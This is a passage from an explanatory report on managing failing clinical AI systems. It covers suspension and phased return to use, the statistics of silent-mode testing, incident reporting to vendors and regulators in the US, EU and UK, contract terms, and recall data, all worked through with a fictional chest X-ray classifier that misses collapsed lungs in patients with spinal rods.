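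Hospitals can measure how much skill clinicians have lost by having them read saved cases without the system a few times a year. In the implant example, if the radiologists' error rate had risen from 4% to 8%, excluding implant patients would still avoid 84 errors a year, but suspending the classifier for everyone would add 392 errors among the other patients. Loss of skill therefore matters much more for full suspension than for a narrow exclusion.

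A drill should also test the practical arrangements. Staff switch the system off for an hour during a quiet period, check that its output has disappeared from every screen, and time how long urgent X-rays wait. Sebin and Karaman Sebin likewise want hospitals to define downtime procedures in advance. Shelmerdine calls for adequate notice, work to maintain skills and a gradual reduction in use. These steps suit a planned withdrawal, such as one for lack of money. An emergency leaves no time for them, so staff need to have practised already.

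The main objection to suspension is Balendran and colleagues' concern, mentioned earlier, that hospitals may simply disable a faulty system and disrupt care. They add that investigating whether a drug caused an adverse event can prevent regulators from withdrawing it wrongly. The London waiting times suggest that such disruption could be serious. But the objection applies to switching a system off and leaving it off, and doesn't justify using a dangerous system while staff investigate. Every suspension should therefore have someone responsible for it, a list of the tests that would settle the question and a date for the committee to review it.

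### Returning a system to use

Before a hospital returns a system to use, it needs a reason to think the problem has gone. The vendor may have retrained the model, or staff may have repaired a faulty data feed. In a case like Michigan's, a change in the patients could resolve the problem without any change to the model. Once COVID-19 cases had fallen, fever might again have indicated what it did before the pandemic, but the hospital would still have had to check.

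A hospital can resume using a system for other patients before it does so for the affected group. The fictional hospital can use its classifier for patients without rods as soon as it is satisfied that this is safe, and keep sending patients with rods straight to a radiologist.

A corrected version must pass a test on saved cases before it returns to use. These should include the affected group and a broad sample of other patients, because an update that fixes one cluster of errors can create another. Balendran and colleagues want developers to make sure that a retrained model does not perform worse on existing data. The hospital should also withhold some of the saved cases from the vendor for this test.

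The system then runs in silent mode on new patients from the affected group. Suppose that it gets 60 implant patients right in a row, which takes about 16 weeks at 200 a year. If its true error rate were p, the chance of no errors in 60 independent cases would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

This is strong evidence that the error rate is no longer 50%, but the rate could still be almost 5%. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the hospital would need about 300 cases without an error.

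Requiring a perfect result would also keep out good systems. A hospital could instead allow a few errors, but then it might accept a system that is only partly fixed:

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 60 | Chance of 5 errors or fewer in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 44% |
| 20% | almost 0 | 1% |

If the test allows no errors, a system as accurate for implant patients as for everyone else would fail it 91% of the time. Allowing five errors fixes this, but a system with a 10% error rate would then pass almost half the time. The hospital needs more cases to tell these two systems apart.

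The test must also include enough patients who have both rods and a collapsed lung. Sixty X-rays with rods would include only about three collapsed lungs. Even if the classifier found all three, its true miss rate could be as high as 63%. Collecting 60 collapsed lungs in patients with rods would take the fictional hospital more than seven years, so it would have to pool cases with other hospitals or keep patients with rods excluded.

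Silent running can also show whether the system is worth bringing back. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests counting the collapsed lungs that the AI found but the original report missed, then dividing by the total number of confirmed cases. If radiologists missed 3 of 60 and the classifier caught 2 of those 3, the result is about 3%. A hospital that uses the classifier only to set the reading order would instead check whether it shortens the wait for urgent cases.

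A hospital should restart a system in stages. The fictional hospital could begin with weekday mornings in one department, when a radiologist can read every X-ray soon after the classifier scores it. Evenings and other departments would follow, and patients with rods would come last. At each stage, the hospital needs enough confirmed diagnoses to judge the results, so stages must be longer when outcomes take weeks to arrive.

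Staff should watch the affected group more closely than usual after the restart. They could repeat the ten-patient test described under monitoring and, if the classifier fails, suspend it again for this group. They should also check whether clinicians are using the system as before. Some may ignore its output because of the earlier errors, and others may assume that the corrected version no longer makes mistakes.

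## Reporting failures to the vendor and the regulator

The fictional hospital has found that its classifier misses about half of the collapsed lungs in patients with spinal rods. It has stopped relying on the classifier for these patients, but it can't repair the model, and other hospitals may be using the same version. The hospital therefore has to tell the vendor, which can correct the software for everyone. In some cases the law also requires a report to the regulator.

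### What each side knows

The hospital has the X-rays, the patients' outcomes and the staff who can explain how they used the result. It doesn't know how many X-rays with rods the vendor used in training, or whether other hospitals have reported the same error. The vendor can find out both, but it rarely learns what happened to the patients.

Suppose the vendor searches its training data and finds 60 X-rays with rods, none of which shows a collapsed lung. The likely cause would then be missing examples, and retraining with such X-rays added might help. If the vendor instead finds thousands, including many with collapsed lungs, it should suspect something else, such as the software that prepares each image. The hospital can't tell these two explanations apart with its own tests.

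*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of problems with medical devices. In 2019, a patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a further scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow's investigation traced the error to an analyst's mistake, not the software. The hospital could hardly have discovered this alone. Manufacturers can also depend on users for information. When a user of a home blood glucose monitor refused to help with troubleshooting, the manufacturer recorded that it did not have enough information to investigate.

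### What to send the vendor

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a standard set of contents for AI incident reports. The fictional hospital's report covers most of their items and adds the steps for reproducing the error:

| Item | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Version numbers of the classifier and of the software that prepares the image; threshold of 0.50 |
| Use and setting | Sets the reading order for emergency chest X-rays |
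| Input | The original X-ray, the processed version and the scanner model |
| Output | Score of 0.31 for collapsed lung, shown as "No urgent findings" |
| Staff response and outcome | Doctor took the X-ray to be clear; chest drain seven hours later, then three days in intensive care |
| Affected group | Patients with metal rods visible beside the spine |
| Recurrence and denominator | Missed 12 of 24 other collapsed lungs in patients with rods, and 12 of 96 in matched controls |
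| How to reproduce it | The same version scores the X-ray 0.31 again; with the rods painted out, it scores 0.68 |
| Action so far | All X-rays with spinal metal go straight to a radiologist |

The denominator matters because "12 missed collapsed lungs" could mean 12 out of 24 or 12 out of 2,400.

Few hospitals will have all this in the first week. The hospital should send the version numbers, the X-ray and a short account within a day or two, so that the vendor can save its own logs and warn other customers. It can send the results of its search of past cases later. For a language model, the hospital should include the saved log in the first report, and can add later how often the error recurs when staff repeat the question.

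The report should include only the patient details the vendor needs. US privacy law (HIPAA) lets a hospital send patient information without consent to a company responsible for an FDA-regulated product, for purposes related to the product's safety. Staff should still remove the name and record number, and give times relative to the scan instead of dates. Some classifiers respond to text markers at the edge of the film, so removing details from an image can change the output. Staff should rerun the edited X-ray and check that it still scores 0.31. They should keep a private list linking each case number to the patient, in case the vendor has questions.

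### What the vendor should send back

The vendor should acknowledge the hospital's report within a day or two and name someone responsible for the case. It should then try to reproduce the error and tell the hospital whether it succeeded. While it looks for the cause, it should advise all its customers on what to do for patients with rods, because hospitals that have never noticed the problem need this advice more than the one that reported it.

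Vendors sometimes reply that the product worked as designed. This may be true, but the hospital still needs to know whether the design covers patients with rods and whether the vendor will change the software, the instructions or neither. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* argues that current rules on planned updates leave it unclear what should happen when evidence from practice shows that an approved system no longer fits. It proposes specifying who may challenge a system on these grounds and who must respond.

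If the vendor supplies a fix, the vendor should also provide its test results for patients with rods and for patients without them. The hospital can compare these with the results of the return-to-use tests described earlier.

### When a fix creates new errors

A model uses the same parameters for all its patients, so a change meant for one group can affect the others. The logistic model from earlier sections shows how:

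p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2x − 4))

In that example, a drug raised the laboratory value x in people without the disease, and a healthy patient with a value of 3 got a risk of 88%. The vendor could change the 4 to a 6, which lowers this patient's risk to 50%. But it also lowers the risk to 50% for a patient with the same value who has the disease and isn't on the drug. If the hospital acts on risks above 60%, the update prevents the false alarm for the first patient but causes the hospital to miss the second patient's disease.

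A better fix gives the model a new input, d, which is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for everyone else:

p(x, d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2x − 4 − 2d))

This changes the risk only for patients on the drug whose records list it, and it will still lower the risk for those who have the disease.

Retraining an image classifier can have similar but less predictable effects. If most of the vendor's new X-rays with rods come from patients with collapsed lungs, the classifier may learn to treat rods as a sign of a collapsed lung. It would then miss fewer cases but flag many people with rods whose lungs are normal.

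The same update can also help one hospital and harm another. Take the earlier implant example, in which the classifier was wrong about 50% of implant patients and 4% of everyone else. Suppose an update reduces the first figure to 10% but raises the second to 5%. Two hospitals each scan 10,000 patients a year:

| Errors per year | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (2% have implants): implant patients | 100 | 20 |
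| Hospital A: other patients | 392 | 490 |
| Hospital A: total | 492 | 510 |
| Hospital B (5% have implants): implant patients | 250 | 50 |
| Hospital B: other patients | 380 | 475 |
| Hospital B: total | 630 | 525 |

The update reduces total errors only where more than about 2.4% of patients have the implant. Hospital A might do better to keep the old version and send implant patients to a radiologist.

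As with monitoring, a small test could easily miss the rise from 4% to 5%. A more efficient test runs both versions on the same saved cases and counts only the patients that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that in 5,000 cases the new version corrects 40 of the old version's errors and makes 90 new ones. If the versions were equally accurate, about 65 of these 130 changes would be new errors, and chance would very rarely produce 90 or more. Staff should also check whether the 90 patients have something in common.

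### Terms to settle in the contract

A hospital has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. The contract can require the vendor to keep logs and old software versions for a fixed number of years and to supply them after an incident. It can also set deadlines for replying to error reports, with a shorter deadline for errors that could cause serious injury.

The hospital should ask the vendor for advance notice of each update, a description of what has changed and accuracy figures for the main patient groups. It also needs the right to delay an update while it tests the new version, and to go back to the old one. A vendor that runs one version for all its customers may refuse to let a hospital choose its version. The hospital can then ask for early access, to allow time to test the new version and prepare to suspend it.

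The contract should state that staff may discuss failures with other hospitals, regulators and patients. Federal rules already stop developers of certified health-record software from forbidding customers to discuss safety problems, but they may not cover the developer of a separate AI tool. Payment terms also matter, because a hospital that must pay the full fee while the tool is suspended has a financial reason to end the suspension early.

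Some contracts make the hospital responsible for every clinical decision, whatever the software displayed. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers may also be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn, and hospitals for introducing or overseeing a system carelessly. A vendor that promises to reply to reports and warn customers therefore also protects itself. Small hospitals may have little power to change a standard contract, but several buying together could ask for the same terms.

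Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, wants vendors to disclose the data they used to develop and test a device on something like a nutrition label. According to Health Data Management, he also advises buyers to ask who else uses the device and whether those settings are comparable. In the fictional case, such a label might have shown before the purchase that the vendor had hardly tested the classifier on patients with rods.

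### The fictional case under US law

US law sets different reporting duties for hospitals and vendors. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a hospital to report when it learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A serious injury is life-threatening, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The woman with spinal rods needed a chest drain and intensive care, so her case probably qualifies. The rules count user error and labelling as possible contributions, so the doctor's misunderstanding of the green message would not exempt the hospital from reporting.

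The hospital has 10 work days to report, according to FindLaw's text of the rule. A report of a serious injury goes to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the hospital doesn't know who the manufacturer is. If the woman had died, the hospital would have had to report to both. The 10 days start when medical staff have information that reasonably suggests a reportable event, so the hospital can't wait for its investigation to finish.

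The vendor must then report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning of the event from any source, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. If the vendor must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, it generally has five work days.

The classifier missed collapsed lungs in 12 other patients. If none of them was seriously injured, the hospital has no legal duty to report their cases. The vendor must report a malfunction that injured nobody only if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury. A device malfunctions when it does not meet its specifications, including any claims on its label, or otherwise does not perform as intended.

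Suppose the classifier is labeled as finding 85% of collapsed lungs. Of 600 collapsed lungs, 24 are in patients with rods. The classifier misses 12 of those and 72 of the other 576, so it still finds 86% overall. The vendor could argue that it meets its specification, even though it misses half of the collapsed lungs in patients with rods.

Poor calibration is even harder to report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease the patient turns out not to have. Even if the device is well calibrated, that should happen to one in five patients given that score, so it doesn't show that anything is wrong. If the device gives 100 patients an 80% risk and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, but nobody could tell from a report about one patient.

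They suggest that manufacturers also report every three months on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. This could reveal some problems that individual reports miss. But manufacturers often won't know that a hospital's patients have changed, so they would still depend on hospitals for that information.

### Corrections and planned updates

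Under a separate set of US rules, 21 CFR 806, a vendor that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting, unless it has already reported the same information under the incident rules. It must keep a record of changes that don't require a report. A correction can be a software update or new instructions, and the FDA may class either as a recall, so a recalled AI device may stay in the hospital.

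The vendor may also need permission for the new version. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the vendor expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. If an update follows the plan, the vendor can release it without a new application.

If the plan allows retraining on more X-rays, the vendor could correct the classifier much sooner. But the plan's tests might require only a minimum overall accuracy, and the update in the implant example could meet that minimum while making more errors in most patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* adds that changes outside the authorized plan, and retraining at a single hospital, may require new validation and change who is liable. A hospital should settle both issues before retraining a vendor's model on its own patients'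 data.

### Software outside device law

These duties apply only to medical devices, and much of the software that hospitals use doesn't count as a device. In 2016, Congress excluded from the definition some programs that give recommendations to clinicians. To be excluded, a program must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the reasons for its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on the recommendations themselves. The fictional classifier analyses images, so it is a device.

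Risk scores built on health records are harder to classify as either regulated devices or exempt software. A doctor can't easily check the basis of a sepsis score that appears as a single number and requires action within minutes. The FDA revised its guidance on this distinction in January 2026, so a hospital should ask the vendor in writing how it classifies the product and why.

Whether a language model counts as a medical device depends largely on the use its developer intends. A model sold to diagnose patients may be one, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't. Programs that only transcribe or summarize notes also generally fall outside device law. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that the FDA has not evaluated or authorized general-purpose commercial models for clinical decision support, although people can get around the controls that developers add to prevent such use.

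If a doctor follows a chatbot's wrong advice and a patient is injured, the hospital and the developer may have no duty to make a device report. The hospital can still investigate the case like any other incident and report it voluntarily to the developer and the FDA.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the vendor must report serious incidents to the national authority, including near misses that might have led to death or serious harm. Inadequate information from the vendor also counts as an incident, so the green message could qualify. National law determines whether the hospital must report too.

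EU law also partly covers gradual problems. A vendor must report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if the increase could affect the balance of benefits and risks. This requirement is closer to reporting drift than anything in the US incident rules, but it still depends on someone noticing the individual errors and reporting them.

Great Britain has had similar rules for manufacturers since June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows EU rules. Clinicians and patients can report problems to the UK regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme.

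| | Hospital | Vendor, serious injury | Vendor, death | Vendor, most urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 work days | 30 days | 30 days | 5 work days |
| European Union | Depends on national law | 15 days, or 10 if the deterioration was unexpected | 10 days | 2 days |
| Great Britain | Usually voluntary | 15 days, or 10 if the deterioration was unexpected | 10 days | 2 days |

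The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. An organization that uses such a system must immediately tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident. For medical devices, providers only have to report breaches of fundamental rights under the Act, because device law already covers injuries. If the fictional classifier turned out to discriminate against an ethnic group, for example, the vendor might have to report this under the Act.

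These duties have not yet taken effect for high-risk systems. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the rules apply, a European hospital that finds a problem like the one with the rods reports it under medical device law.

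### What the US records contain

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA, from 2015 to October 2021, about devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm. Problems with getting data into the device accounted for 218 of the events (82%), but most of these had little to do with AI. In 203 of them, the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical or electrical fault. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

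The analysis attributed only 25 events mainly to algorithm errors. Of the 43 events with harm, 23 involved extra X-ray exposure, mostly because staff had to repeat a scan.

Problems with how people used the devices were rarer but more dangerous. Of the 18 such events, 10 harmed someone. Five reports concerned people who used a consumer heart monitor during a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". The manufacturer blamed the users, because the monitor is designed to detect irregular rhythms and can't detect a heart attack. But at least one of them delayed seeking help because of the result. It was correct in a narrow sense but falsely reassuring, like the green message in the fictional case.

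Babic and colleagues found 943 reports for 2010 to 2023, and the most-reported products were different. A system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor accounted for 594. The totals therefore depend heavily on which devices researchers count as AI. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports were classed as deaths, but in one case the family later said the device was not involved, and in the other nothing indicated that it was.

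*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized. It counts each combination of recall number and device separately, so a single fault shared by four devices could count as four recalls. In November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved.

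*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, counting each recalled device once. The figure comes from an earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), so the two studies don't confirm each other. The data end in August 2024, three months before Lee and colleagues searched for recalls. The later search and a different way of matching recalls to devices may explain why they found more recalled devices.

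Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Only about 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year. Many AI devices were new when the study ended and hadn't had time for a late recall, which makes early recalls look more common. Reuters reports that the number of authorized AI devices has doubled since 2022.

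In both sets of data, manufacturers more often recalled devices that had no reported clinical study. Windecker and colleagues report that manufacturers recalled 17 of 218 devices without a study (7.8%) and 13 of 505 with one (2.6%). Physical equipment may explain part of the difference, since a recall of an AI-enabled scanner may concern a loose part. Software-only devices made up nearly three-quarters of the 903 devices but only 14 of the 43 recalled.

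None of these figures gives a rate of harm, because nobody collects the number of patients on whom hospitals used each device, and many injured patients never appear in a report. Ren and colleagues found no FDA report or European safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though they matched records by name and may have missed some. Manufacturers can also recall a device before it hurts anyone. A company may have many reports and recalls because its product is dangerous, because it is widely used, or because its staff are unusually careful.

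### What the TruDi reports can prove

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent had sold the system for about three years when it announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. Reuters counted eight unconfirmed reports to the FDA from before the change, seven about malfunctions and one about an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 more, also unconfirmed.

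The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people up to November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for an instrument inside the patient's head. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, denies this. It told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent has also denied the lawsuits' allegations, and says in court filings that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

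Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. But if surgeons used the system nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would have stayed about the same. Publicity or a more diligent safety department could also have increased reporting. The public account doesn't include the number of operations before and after the change.

It is also unclear whether the machine learning caused the alleged errors. Acclarent says this part of the software identifies anatomical structures and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses. An instrument could appear in the wrong place for other reasons, such as a faulty sensor or poor alignment between the scan and the patient's head.

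Investigators could learn much more from the recordings of each operation by rerunning the calculations with the old and new software and comparing the instrument's displayed position with its actual one. They would also need the number of operations with each version. Without this evidence, the reports are a good reason to investigate TruDi but can't show whether the AI made it more dangerous. The company's denial doesn't settle the question either, since incomplete reports are also poor evidence that a product is safe.

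### Confidential and public reports

The FDA may have limited capacity to follow up on such reports. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with AI devices after losing key staff. The government said it was trying to increase the agency's capacity.

On 18 November 2026, Schabacker announced that ECRI had extended its existing network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and that it too had begun to receive reports. He also said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use, and that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part. He named no hospitals and gave no timetable or contract value.

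The two projects could complement each other. Hospitals in the evaluation could record how often they use a device, which is the missing figure needed to calculate a failure rate. The reporting network could pick up rare failures at hospitals outside the evaluation. It's too early to know whether either project will work.

The usefulness of such a network will depend partly on who can see the reports. Staff are more likely to describe near misses and their own mistakes if nobody can use the report against them. US law already keeps much of what hospitals send to officially listed patient safety organizations out of court. Confidential reports can also include more of the clinical detail that investigators need to find a cause.

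But confidentiality can leave other hospitals unaware of a danger. If the fictional hospital's report stayed private, another hospital could keep using the same classifier for patients with rods. Outside researchers couldn't check whether the vendor's explanation was right, and a patient might never learn why their diagnosis came late.

Public reports avoid these problems but are easy to misread, as the two supposed deaths in the glucose monitor's records show. They can also put careful companies at a disadvantage. Babic and colleagues suggest that some products may have the most reports in the FDA's data because their manufacturers are especially diligent about reporting.

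A hospital could send the full case file in confidence to both the vendor and a network such as ECRI's, along with any report the law requires. The network could then publish a short notice with the product, the affected versions, the group of patients and the interim advice. For the fictional classifier, the notice could read "may miss collapsed lungs in patients with metal spinal rods; send these X-rays straight to a radiologist." Other hospitals could act on this without learning anything about the woman or the doctor who read her X-ray. The network should publish the notice before the cause is certain, marked as provisional, because another hospital can easily reroute a few X-rays a week.
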